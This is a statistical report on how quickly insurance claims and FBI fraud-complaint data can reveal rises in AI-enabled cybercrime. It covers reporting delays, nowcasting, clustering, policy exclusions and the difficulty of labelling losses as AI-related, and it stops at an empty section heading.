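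More elaborate nowcasts let the reporting share vary and use data from neighbouring months, but they are still limited by the reports that have arrived. Xu and colleagues tested their model on artificial data generated by a process of the same form as the model, and the correlation between the estimated and true counts was still only 0.55. Rapid growth also biases many models, because they smooth the series by assuming that each period will resemble the last. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) reduced this bias with a smoothing method better suited to trends, but a slight bias remained while cases were growing or shrinking exponentially.

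A nowcast, like an alarm, needs to be tested on the data available at the time. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021) did this for COVID-19 deaths in Brazil by fitting several models to each weekly release from 5 October to 30 November 2020, then comparing their estimates with the counts in the most recent release. Such tests require old versions of the data, which many databases overwrite. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) avoided this problem by saving weekly copies of a database of political violence for almost a year and noting when each event first appeared. Anyone could start doing the same with a database of AI incidents.

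### When reporting speeds up

Both methods rely on a stable reporting pattern. Suppose the true number of claims stays at 100, but victims start reporting faster and 50% of claims arrive within the month instead of 40%. The insurer receives 50 reports, divides by 0.4 and gets 125, which is 25% too high.

An analyst cannot tell this error from a real increase in the latest month until later reports arrive. If the cumulative shares are now 50%, 80%, 95% and 100% instead of 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%, the estimate for the first affected month will fall from 125 to 114, then to 106 and finally to 100. After a real rise to 120, the estimate would stay near 120. Repeated downward revisions therefore suggest a change in reporting, but they take months to appear.

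AI could shorten reporting delays at several stages. Security software that uses AI may find intruders sooner, and a chatbot that drafts an insurance claim or a police complaint could help victims file days earlier. AI may also lead victims to report losses they would otherwise not have reported, and later revisions would not remove that increase. Criminals' use of AI could shorten the delay too. BakerHostetler expects automation to shorten the time between an attacker's first access and serious damage, and a ransom demand is hard to overlook. A tool that made extortion more common could therefore also make reports arrive sooner, and the nowcast would exaggerate a real increase.

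The evidence that AI has already sped up discovery is mixed. In IBM's 2025 study, the mean time to identify and contain a breach fell to 241 days, a nine-year low according to PYMNTS's *IBM Finds Improper Controls in 97% of AI-Related Data Breaches*, and IBM credited AI-powered defences. A year later the mean had risen to 247 days, although half of the breached organisations were using AI agents to hunt for and respond to threats, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Companies that used AI extensively detected and contained breaches faster than those that did not, but they may also have had better security teams.

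A change in the mix of crimes can make the correction for delays wrong, even if victims of each crime report as promptly as before. This has already happened in cyber insurance, for reasons unrelated to AI. Ransomware claims tend to settle quickly, whereas data breaches lead to lawsuits that take years. *Cyber loss modeling needs update as ransomware trends fragment* (Araullo, 2025) describes an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers had paid out a larger share of their estimated losses early on for policies from 2019 to 2021, when ransomware was spreading. Projections based on older patterns were too high for those years. For 2022 and 2023 the pattern moved back towards the old one, possibly because criminals had started threatening to leak data as well as lock it.

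Slower reporting can hide a real increase. Avanzi and colleagues found that the share of breaches reported within the quarter in which they occurred fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. An analyst in 2021 who estimated the latest quarter's total by dividing the breaches reported so far by 30% would have missed about half of them, while, by their estimate, breaches were becoming more frequent. They advise against using the basic chain-ladder for such data and use a model in which the reporting pattern can change.

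A simple safeguard is to count claims by report date as well as event date. In the example of faster reporting, the insurer would receive 110 reports in each of the first two months, 105 in the third and 100 from then on, so the false signal is small and disappears by the fourth month. However, a real, sudden rise to 120 claims a month would look gradual, with 108 reports in the first month, then 114, 118 and 120.

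### Waiting for publication

Insurers see their own claims as they arrive, but everyone else has to wait for published figures. The FBI released its statistics on internet crime in 2025 on 6 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. By then, a fraud from early January 2025 was 15 months old, and one from the middle of the year was nine months old. Industry studies can be slower. In September 2025, Carrier Management (2025) covered a new analysis of 10,402 cyber insurance claims, the oldest from incidents in 2020.

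The table compares the annual schedule with two faster ones. Each wait is the time from the event to publication if victims report at once.

| Schedule | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, three months after the year ends | 3 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| Quarterly, one month after the quarter ends | 1 month | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| Monthly, two weeks after the month ends | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 1 month |

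Annual totals also dilute a change that comes late in the year. If fraud rose by 20% on 1 October 2025, the total for 2025 would be only 5% higher than without the rise. The total for 2026 would show a clear increase, but on the same schedule that total would not be published until April 2027, 18 months after the change.

Some data are available sooner. Insurers first hear of a loss when the policyholder notifies them, and Insurance Journal's *Behind the Surge* (2025) recommends that they acknowledge a cyber claim within an hour and contact the policyholder within a day. Insurers could pool daily counts of these notices long before they know what the claims will cost. Banks record every transfer immediately, but a transfer does not count as fraud until someone disputes it, so bank data still include the delay in discovery. Avanzi and colleagues note that state attorneys general update their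 breach databases daily, and California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report a collision within ten days.

Early records contain less detail about each case. A first notice may not identify the method of attack or whether the criminals used AI. Many claims also end without payment. In Washington's malpractice data, fewer than half of the claims that closed from 2020 to 2024 ended with a payment to the claimant. Claims that end without payment matter little for early warning if their share stays the same, because a rise in notices would still reflect a rise in losses.

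### Total delay and growth

The total delay is roughly the statistical delay plus the reporting delay. For the insurer with 100 claims a month, a sudden 20% rise takes 2.4 months to detect with complete counts, and waiting for each month's count to be complete would add three months. A nowcast, which uses partial counts and updates them as reports arrive, adds only about one month, the average reporting delay in the triangle, provided that the reporting pattern stays the same. Reporting delays for breach notices average well over half a year, so most of the wait comes from reporting even after a correction.

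How much this matters depends on how fast harm is growing:

harm at the alarm = harm at the start × 2^(total delay / doubling time)

| Total delay | Possible source of the alarm | Growth if harm doubles every 12 months | Growth if harm doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | A large insurer's monthly nowcast | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 9 months | Breach notices that arrive half a year late | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
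| 15 months | An annual report, for growth that began in January | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 27 months | The same report, plus a year to bring in a rule | 4.8 times | 23 times |

When harm doubles at regular intervals, about half of all the harm so far has occurred in the latest doubling period. Just before the FBI publishes its next annual report, its latest figures will be 15 months out of date. They would cover about 42% of all losses to date from a type of fraud whose cumulative losses double every year, and only 18% if those losses double every six months.

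A stable reporting delay does not change the growth rate. If frauds double every year and victims take as long to report them as before, reports will also double every year. An analyst can then project the latest complete figure forward, but has to assume that growth continued through the months not yet covered.

Steep growth is also easier to detect than a single 20% step if it affects the whole series. If all of the insurer's claims started doubling every year, the cumulative sum would raise an alarm after three or four months, or after about two if they doubled every six months. But new forms of crime usually start as a small part of the total. Suppose that five of the 100 monthly claims involve AI, and that their number doubles every year while the other 95 stay constant. The total would reach only 105 after one year and 115 after two. By a rough calculation, the alarm would come after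 about a year and a half, when claims involving AI had almost tripled. A separate count of those claims would raise it in less than a year, but only if the insurer could reliably tell which claims involved AI.

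## Evidence from insurance claims

Insurers have only recently begun to label claims that involve AI, so no one has a long series of them to test for a change. Insurers do have claims from the rise of ransomware, which became the main cost in cyber insurance between about 2018 and 2021, before criminals had today's AI tools. Those claims show how soon claims data reflect a new danger.

### The ransomware wave

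The loss ratio, a common measure of an insurer's results, is the cost of claims (including legal defence and estimates for unsettled cases) as a share of premiums. *The Most Undervalued Asset in Insurance* charts US cyber loss ratios up to 2020 with data from the broker Aon and the rating agency Fitch. For 2021, the table uses Aon's ratio for all cyber cover, from *US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops* (2022), and Fitch's for stand-alone policies, from *US Cyber-Insurance Claims, Payments Grew Rapidly in Recent Years*. Aon's *2023 U.S. Cyber Market Update* gives the ratios for 2022 and 2023. The 2024 ratio comes from Tashima, who chairs the American Academy of Actuaries' committee on cyber risk, and the 2025 ratio from the rating agency AM Best, in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

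The last column shows US insurers' premiums divided by their number of policies. Both numbers come from the 2021 and 2025 editions of the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state regulators.

| Year | Loss ratio, all cyber cover | Loss ratio, stand-alone policies | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
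| 2017 | 32% | 35% | $726 |
| 2018 | 35% | 34% | $677 |
| 2019 | 45% | 47% | $682 |
| 2020 | 67% | 73% | $685 |
| 2021 | 66% | 65% | $1,288 |
| 2022 | 45% | | $1,856 |
| 2023 | 42% | | $1,659 |
| 2024 | 49% | | $1,621 |
| 2025 | 53% | | |

Ransom demands had generally stayed below $20,000 for several years. In autumn 2019 they began to climb steeply, and demands above $1 million were soon no longer rare. Claims rose within months. In Actuarial Review's *Cyber Challenges*, Jon Laux of Aon says the loss ratio turned in 2019, and insurers started to notice rising losses late that year. Prices rose sharply only later. They had fallen every quarter from the end of 2016 to the end of 2018 and crept up in 2019, but the first quarterly increase above 10% came at the end of 2020, about a year after ransom demands began to climb. The average premium per policy hardly changed in 2020, then almost doubled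 in 2021.

Some of that lag is normal in insurance. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) explains that premiums lag the cost of claims and calls recent claims a "leading indicator" of the coming year's rates. Claims can therefore give early warning of changes in insurance prices, even though they come after the harm.

People outside the industry had to wait longer for a clear signal. Fitch put the average stand-alone loss ratio for 2015 to 2019 at 42%, according to Insurance Journal (2021). If that is a simple average, the ratios for 2015 and 2016 must have averaged about 47%, so the 47% for 2019 would not have looked unusual. The first ratio clearly above the earlier range was the 73% for 2020, which Fitch published in May 2021, about a year and a half after ransom demands began to climb.

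A count of claims would have been even less help. Aon found that the average claim grew from $48,709 in 2019 to $74,354 in 2020. But in NAIC data cited by AM Best, the number of claims per policy stayed almost the same, at 5.62 per 1,000. (Actuarial Review prints "per 100", but that would mean about 226,000 claims from four million policies, nearly seven times the 33,561 that NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) counts for 2023.) The number of policies grew by 21% in 2020, so the number of claims must have grown by about as much, only because more companies had cover. Someone watching total claims would have misread the cause of that increase, and claims per policy would have given no sign that the average claim was growing.

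The steady frequency hid a large change in the kind of attack. According to Aon, ransomware rose 621% between the fourth quarters of 2018 and 2020, while other data breaches fell 84%. A separate quarterly count of ransomware claims would have given by far the best warning, and insurers would only have had to record the type of attack consistently.

So claims gave insurers a warning only after the wave had begun, but the warning was still useful because the wave lasted for years. Insurers had time to raise prices and require better security from their customers. Public statistics confirmed the change when the industry was already reacting to it.

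The table also shows why the loss ratio is a poor measure of harm. The ratio fell by about a third between 2021 and 2022 because customers were paying much more for cover. Multiplying each ratio by that year's premiums gives losses of roughly $3.2 billion in 2021 and $3.3 billion in 2022.

Price changes are now raising the ratio instead of lowering it. The 2025 ratio was the first above 50% since the ransomware wave, but by March 2026 AM Best had counted eight consecutive quarters of price cuts. A 5% price cut would by itself have raised the 2024 ratio from 48.7% to 51.3%, more than half of the actual increase. Claims by third parties, such as customers who sue after a breach, were also rising by 30%. The higher ratio is therefore weak evidence that crime has become worse and no evidence about AI.

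### What individual insurers found in 2025 and 2026

Individual insurers publish more detail than the national totals. Coalition, which sells cyber insurance along with security monitoring, analysed claims from 2025 in its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). The data cover more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Coalition counts a case as business email compromise (BEC) when an attacker gets into an inbox, and counts fraudulent transfers of money separately. The last column below shows the changes in frequency and severity multiplied together.

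| Type of claim | Claims per 100 policyholders | Change from 2024 | Average loss | Change from 2024 | Change in cost per policyholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1.54 | +3% | $116,000 | −19% | −17% |
| BEC | 0.47 | +15% | $27,000 | −28% | −17% |
| Funds transfer fraud | 0.42 | −18% | $141,000 | −14% | −29% |
| Ransomware | 0.32 | about 0% | $262,000 | −19% | −19% |

BEC is the only one of the three main types that became more frequent, and AI could plausibly help criminals commit it. But the increase is small relative to the chance variation expected in this much data. If there were 100,000 policyholders in each year, BEC claims would have risen from about 410 to 470, a difference of about two standard errors if the claims were independent and less if they were clustered.

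The two kinds of email crime also overlap, because 52% of funds transfer frauds began with a compromised inbox. Their combined frequency fell slightly, from 0.92 to 0.89 claims per 100 policyholders. Criminals may have broken into more inboxes while companies stopped more of the attacks before any money left. If so, attackers became more active but caused less harm.

Ransomware losses also diverged from the threat. The average initial demand rose by 47% to more than $1 million, but 86% of victims refused to pay, and the average loss fell. Statistics on realised losses would therefore show an improvement in a year when attackers had become more aggressive.

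Later figures from the same insurer, Coalition, are more worrying. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) reports that Coalition's overall claims frequency was fairly stable from 2022 through 2025, but that BEC frequency rose by 30% in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. This fits the annual figure, since a 30% increase confined to the second half of a year raises the year's total by 15%. The further rise in 2026 is better evidence of a real change than the size of the first jump, because a chance cluster would normally subside. Woods, who works at Coalition, thinks AI-enabled automation contributed, but claims data alone cannot establish this.

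Woods also describes a 2026 claim in which an employee joined a video call with a deepfake of the parent company's chief executive and sent $190,000 to criminals in Hong Kong. Diverted payments like this one, however, had become rarer in Coalition's data the year before.

Chubb's report gives the number of claims per 100 policies for the six years through December 2025, but not the number of policies. The following figures are for Europe and the UK, with small US companies for comparison.

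| Year | Small companies | Mid-sized companies | Large companies | Small US companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.58 | 3.00 | 5.39 | 2.55 |
| 2021 | 1.53 | 4.32 | 3.89 | 2.06 |
| 2022 | 1.25 | 2.80 | 3.27 | 1.19 |
| 2023 | 1.04 | 1.88 | 2.81 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | 0.85 | 1.98 | 2.31 | 1.21 |
| 2025 | 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.39 |

Claims from small European companies rose by 86% in 2025, which brought their frequency from the lowest point in the series back to its 2020 level. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) interprets the rise as a sign that criminals were targeting these companies more. Mid-sized and large companies in the same region had their lowest claim frequencies since 2020, and claims from small US companies rose by 15%. If AI had made attacks on small businesses much easier everywhere, the US claims should have risen by more than 15%.

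Without the number of policies, nobody outside Chubb can tell how much of the 86% increase is due to chance. With 10,000 policies, claims would have risen from 85 to 158, far more than chance would explain if the claims were independent. With 1,000 policies, they would have risen from about 9 to 16, which could easily be chance. It is also unclear which companies count as "small", because Chubb's global report sets the limit for European companies at $10 million in revenue and its European page sets it at $99 million.

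Chubb credits AI with reducing the frequency of claims through better detection, and also blames it for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Both may be true, but claims data can hardly test this account, because either a rise or a fall in the figures would fit it.

Resilience insures mid-sized and large companies, and its midyear report covers claims from January 2024 to June 2026. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) states that none of the losses in the first half of 2026 came from an AI-specific method of attack. The term covers attacks on or by AI systems, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, but not phishing messages that AI helped to write. AI could therefore still play a large role in ordinary fraud, and Resilience believes it does.

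A method may also be in use even if no claims involve it. If an insurer has 300 independent claims and none involve the method, its true share of claims could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Resilience's evidence for AI's role is that phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud grew from 17.7% of losses in the first half of 2024 to 85.3% two years later. But a share can rise because other losses fall, and incidents at suppliers fell from 81.5% of losses to 2.3% over the same period. If phishing cost $18 million out of a total of $100 million, and $79 million of supplier losses then disappeared, phishing would make up 86% of the remaining total even though its cost had not changed.

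The share of losses attributed to each method of entry is especially unstable when rare, expensive events cause most of the losses. Ransomware accounted for 5.8% of Resilience's claims but 73% of its losses in 2026, so how a few gangs broke into a few companies could determine most of the breakdown. The number of phishing claims per policyholder would be much better evidence.

### Marsh's two fortnights

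Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May 2026 and 105 in the last two weeks of October, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, attributed a significant number of the incidents to AI.

If incidents occur independently, the variance of the difference between two Poisson counts is about the sum of the counts, so the difference in standard errors is

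z = (105 − 48) / √(105 + 48) ≈ 4.6

If incidents were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only a few times in a million. But cyber incidents often come in clusters. If they arrived in groups of five, the variance would be five times as large and z would fall to about 2.1, which chance would produce about once in 25 comparisons. With groups of ten, z would be about 1.5, which chance would produce about once in seven. Marsh has not published the typical cluster size, so the doubling could be overwhelming evidence of a change or hardly any.

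The gap between Marsh's two fortnights could also arise by chance if they were the highest and lowest of the 12 from late May to late October. If the underlying rate stayed constant and the variance was five times the Poisson value, the highest of 12 counts would exceed the lowest by about 2.3 standard errors on average, slightly more than Marsh's gap. Marsh may not have picked the extremes, since late October was probably the latest period available for an interview in mid-November. We cannot tell from two points whether incidents climbed steadily or jumped in one bad fortnight, and the difference between spring and autumn may be partly seasonal.

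Marsh also did not say how many clients it had. This omission matters less over five months than it would over several years, because the client base would have had to more than double in that time to account for the whole increase. A change in reporting is a more plausible explanation, since clients who had read about AI-enabled hacking all summer may have started to notify their broker of minor incidents.

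Aon's clients reported 1,228 incidents in 2024, according to the NAIC's 2025 report. That is about 47 per fortnight, which gives a rough baseline for a large broker. By comparison, Marsh's count for May looks ordinary and its count for October looks high, although the two brokers have different clients. The figures justify an investigation, and Marsh could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing its counts for every fortnight since early 2025, along with the number of clients and the number of separate attacks.

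### Who is insured, and for what

Claims data cover only insured companies, a group that is unrepresentative and changes over time. Tashima reports that 60% to 70% of corporations with revenue above $1 billion buy cyber insurance, but only 10% to 20% of those with revenue between $10 million and $100 million do. GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the share of one broker's clients with cyber cover rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020. The pool of policyholders was therefore changing quickly when ransomware attacks surged.

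A moderate change in this mix can look like a change in crime. In Coalition's 2025 data, companies with revenue above $100 million made 5.72 claims per 100 policyholders, while those below $25 million made 1.21. If an insurer covered only these two groups, and the larger companies rose from 5% to 10% of its customers, its overall claims frequency would rise by 16% even though no company had become more likely to suffer an attack. That is about as large as Coalition's increase in BEC.

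Average losses are just as sensitive to the mix of customers. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), the analysis of 10,402 cyber claims mentioned earlier, found that 24% of claims from companies with revenue of at least $2 billion cost $5 million or more, compared with 0.7% of claims from smaller companies. A few more large customers could raise an insurer's average loss considerably.

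Some of the largest losses never become claims. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025 cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, according to Chubb, and Tashima notes that the carmaker had no cyber insurance. The retailer Co-op also had no cyber insurance and lost £120 million in profit that year, whereas its competitor Marks & Spencer expected to recover more than £100 million from insurers after a similar attack. In the US, some big companies now cover cyber risks through insurers they own. An AM Best analyst quoted in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* points out that the NAIC's data do not reflect this cover.

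Insurers also change which losses lead to claims. A deductible (or retention) is the part of a loss that the customer bears, and losses below it usually produce no claim. Suppose losses follow the lognormal distribution used earlier, with a median of $10,000 and a sigma of 2. Raising the deductible from $10,000 to $25,000 would then eliminate about 35% of claims, even if criminals attacked just as often.

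Insurers tightened their terms on a large scale after the ransomware wave. The NAIC reports that they raised retentions and, in some industries, cut limits from $10 million to $5 million. According to Actuarial Review, AIG required clients to bear half of any ransomware loss, and some insurers declined to renew certain policies. In Chubb's data, claims from small US companies fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022. Chubb credits its clients' better security, which probably did help, but higher retentions and stricter selection of customers would also have reduced claims.

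Insurers' efforts to reduce losses also make insured companies less and less representative of companies in general. *The Most Undervalued Asset in Insurance* describes how the ransomware wave mostly hit companies with poor security, and how insurers then pressed customers to adopt backups, two-factor authentication and better detection software. Coalition also helps customers recover stolen money, and got back $21.8 million in 2025. If AI made attacks more effective, an insurer that responded quickly might see little change in its claims while uninsured companies suffered far more.

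### Claims without an AI label

Insurance records cannot help detect changes in harm from AI if they omit AI's role, even if the sample of companies is perfect. US insurers report their cyber business to the NAIC on a form that covers premiums, policies, losses, expenses and numbers of claims. The form has no field for the cause of a loss, so it cannot be used to identify losses involving AI, just as it could not be used to identify ransomware losses in 2020.

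A revision of that form shows how easily a new category can disrupt a data series. The number of claims rose by almost 40% in 2024, to about 46,900, while the number of policies stayed flat. That year, the NAIC began to distinguish primary policies from excess policies, which pay only when a loss exceeds the primary policy's limit. Judging by the published closure rates, about 14,700 of the claims were on excess policies, which is more than the increase of 13,400.

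Insurers closed 21 excess claims without payment for every one they paid. Many of the unpaid claims were probably precautionary notices, in which a company told all its insurers about one incident. If earlier totals left out most of these notices, the new form largely explains the apparent surge. The NAIC gives no comparable figure for 2023, so this remains possible.

Allianz Commercial, which insures large businesses, argues that AI losses are already substantial but are recorded under other types of insurance claim. In a November 2026 report, it acknowledged that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data. According to its announcement, insurers may record such losses under cyber, crime, product liability or directors' and officers' insurance, the last of which covers executives against lawsuits over their decisions (LiveNews.co.nz, *Allianz*, 2026). *AI Losses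 Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers are not yet equipped to track AI-driven claims.

Allianz proposes four categories of loss. In a "direct" loss, an AI system causes the harm, as when a driver-assistance system allegedly fails to detect a vehicle. An "AI-related" loss arises from the business around AI, for example when shareholders sue because they believe executives exaggerated what their AI could do. An "AI-accelerated" loss involves a criminal who uses AI. An "AI-dependency" loss occurs when an ordinary failure costs more because a company relies on AI. Allianz handled one such case, in which an outage stopped the AI that a retailer used to manage its stock, and warehouses had to work from paper.

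These categories resolve an apparent contradiction between Allianz and Resilience. The phishing losses that Resilience excludes from its count of AI-specific attacks would be AI-accelerated losses in Allianz's scheme if there were proof that the criminals had used AI. Such proof is often impossible to get, and Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it.

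Allianz's claim that confirmed losses are "just the tip of the iceberg" is plausible, but insurers don't have the evidence to confirm it, and Allianz sells cover for such losses. Better labelling will also create a misleading trend. If claims handlers recognise AI in 5% of the cases where it played a part this year and in 15% next year, recorded AI losses will triple even if the true number stays the same. Insurers could correct for this by having the same team re-examine a random sample of old claims under the new labelling rules.

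Policy wording also distorts claims data, because insurers do not pay for losses that their policies exclude. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND examined insurers' filings with US state regulators for a report published in September 2026. According to a summary by Hinton (2026), *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, some insurers exclude AI losses, others cover them explicitly, and the largest group has policies that do not mention AI.

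The exclusions can be very broad. One filed by the insurer Berkley applies to the use, development and deployment of AI, and to executives' statements about it. Verisk, whose standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, but RAND has no data on how many insurers adopted them. Other insurers provide cover, such as Coalition, which has explicitly included fraudulent payment instructions that involve deepfakes since March 2024.

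RAND identified the exclusions directly but inferred which policies were silent by elimination. It also relied mainly on filings by state-licensed insurers, but nearly two-thirds of US cyber premiums now go to "surplus lines" insurers, which operate outside the ordinary licensing system. Still, other evidence is consistent with RAND's finding about silent policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in silent cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also hold that existing liability policies cover AI, but they are much less worried about it and expect explicit cover to develop as cyber insurance did.

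A policy that doesn't mention AI may well pay for an AI-related loss, but the insurer records the claim under an old label, and a dispute over the wording can delay it for years. If the policy excludes AI, the claim doesn't appear in the statistics at all. Suppose AI-related losses grow from 100 to 150 a year while the share of policies with exclusions rises from zero to 40%. Insurers would then record 90 losses, 10% fewer than before, even though actual losses rose by 50%.

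### What claims can do well

Despite these problems, claims have advantages over most other records of harm. An insurer pays claims with its own money, so it has reason to check that a loss occurred and how large it was. It also knows how many policies it has sold, to whom and on what terms, so it can calculate a rate, whereas most databases offer only a count. In *Resilience analysis shows AI is strengthening existing cyber attack method* (Mixides, 2026), Vishaal Hariprasad, the chief executive of Resilience, makes a similar case, saying that headlines show that AI is changing cyber risk and claims help to show where that risk leads to financial loss.

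Claims data can also be available quickly. Marsh's count for late October was public by 17 November, less than three weeks after the period ended. Insurers have the information needed to correct many of the distortions. They could follow a fixed group of customers who renew each year, apply the highest deductible of the period to every loss, and count incidents under the same definitions throughout, including incidents they don't pay for because of an exclusion. A fixed group gradually becomes less typical as companies grow or leave, but analysts can measure that change.

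Coalition's figures give a rough idea of how quickly such a series could reveal a change. At the 2024 rate, 100,000 policyholders would make about 34 BEC claims a month. If claims were reported promptly, a cumulative sum test set to give one false alarm in ten years would detect a sudden 30% rise in about three months. If clustering raised the variance fivefold, detection would take nine or ten months. Ten insurers of that size could pool their counts and detect a 10% rise in two to three months if claims were independent, or in eight or nine months with the same clustering. It would take longer if the same attacks hit customers of all ten insurers.

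## Evidence from fraud complaints, breach reports and victim surveys

Anyone can report a fraud to the authorities, so complaint databases contain far more cases than any one insurer's claims, and they include individuals and companies without cyber insurance. Their main weakness is that most victims never complain, and a change in the share who do looks the same in the data as a change in crime. Breach reports have a similar problem. Victim surveys largely avoid it, but few are big enough to detect a modest change.

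### A million complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The total for 2024 was 859,532, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Reported losses rose by 26% to $20.877 billion, because the number of complaints rose by 17% and the average loss per complaint by about 7%.

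An increase of 149,000 complaints is too large to be due to chance. Even if clustering made the variance a hundred times the Poisson value, the increase would be about eleven standard errors. Either crime or reporting changed, but annual losses show no obvious break around the time AI tools became widespread.

| Year | Reported losses | Increase | Percentage increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | |
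| 2021 | $6.9 billion | $2.7 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | $3.4 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $4.1 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $4.3 billion | 26% |

Losses grew fastest in percentage terms in 2021 and 2022, mostly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the two largest increases in dollars are the two most recent. People can therefore use the same data to argue that AI has accelerated fraud, by charting dollars, or to deny it, by charting percentages.

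Most of the growth since 2020 came from larger losses per complaint. The number of complaints rose by only 27% in those five years, while the average loss roughly quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,699. As with insurance claims, a small group accounts for much of the money. In 2025, 18,589 people each lost more than $100,000 in complaints involving cryptocurrency. They made up less than 2% of complainants but lost at least $1.9 billion.

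The breakdown by type of crime is more informative than the total. Complaints about investment fraud rose by 52% in 2025 and complaints about criminals posing as government officials by 87%, while phishing complaints fell by 1%. Complaints about BEC rose by 16%, but this does not necessarily confirm the 15% rise in Coalition's BEC claims, because the FBI defines BEC as a scam to obtain unauthorised transfers of money. That is closer to what Coalition calls funds transfer fraud, for which claims fell by 18%.

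Some jumps in the FBI's data are hard to believe. The number of phishing complaints from people aged 60 or over rose about seventeenfold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while phishing complaints from all ages fell by more than a third. Complainants do not have to give their age, so a change in the form, or in how many people give their age, is a more likely explanation than a real shift in phishing towards older people.

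The loss figures also cover different things for different crimes. Ransomware victims reported losses of $32 million to the FBI in 2025, or about $9,000 per complaint, whereas Coalition's average ransomware claim cost $262,000. The FBI says its figure normally excludes lost business, wages and equipment, and that some victims report no loss. Even a large change in the cost of ransomware might therefore not show up in the FBI's figures.

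Monthly complaint counts would be large enough to allow fast detection of a rise. The FBI receives about 2,000 complaints of business email compromise (BEC) a month. A cumulative sum test set to give one false alarm in ten years would detect a sudden 20% rise in one to two months, even if the variance were ten times the Poisson value. The FBI would have to publish monthly counts instead of annual ones, and the share of victims who complain would have to stay the same.

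### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI first used an AI label for complaints in its report for 2025. The label covered 22,364 complaints (about 2% of the total) with losses of $893 million (about 4%).

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when it refers to AI. Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the type of crime. The definition does not require proof that the criminals used AI. A complaint about a bogus fund that promised profits from "AI trading" would count even if people had written every message by hand. If criminals used a chatbot to polish the email for a forged invoice, the complaint would count only if the victim suspected this and mentioned it.

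The shares for individual crimes suggest that the label depends heavily on what victims can see.

| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints labelled AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and similar fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
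| BEC | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

Business email compromise (BEC) and phishing have the lowest shares of complaints, although the FBI warns that chatbots can quickly write official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name. Victims are unlikely to be able to tell whether a chatbot wrote such an email. A deepfake of a celebrity endorsing an investment is easier to recognise, at least afterwards.

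The FBI notes that investment losses labelled AI came to $632 million, out of more than $8 billion, and concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That may well be true, but the gap does not show it, because the figures would look the same if AI had played no part in the other cases. The label includes some cases without AI and misses others that involved it, so the $893 million could be too high or too low.

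The total number of AI complaints also does not match the breakdown by crime type. The FBI states that each complaint has exactly one crime type and that the AI label is available only after someone selects that type. Yet the crime types listed for AI complaints add up to 13,496, about 8,900 short of the total. The complaints missing from the breakdown account for only 11% of the losses, so they affect a trend in counts much more than a trend in dollars.

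A single year's figure can't show a trend. The next report will allow a comparison, but a rise could mean only that more victims had learned to suspect AI, just as better labelling would inflate insurers' counts. Correcting for this requires examining the complaints more closely, which is part of the problem of attribution.

### How many victims complain

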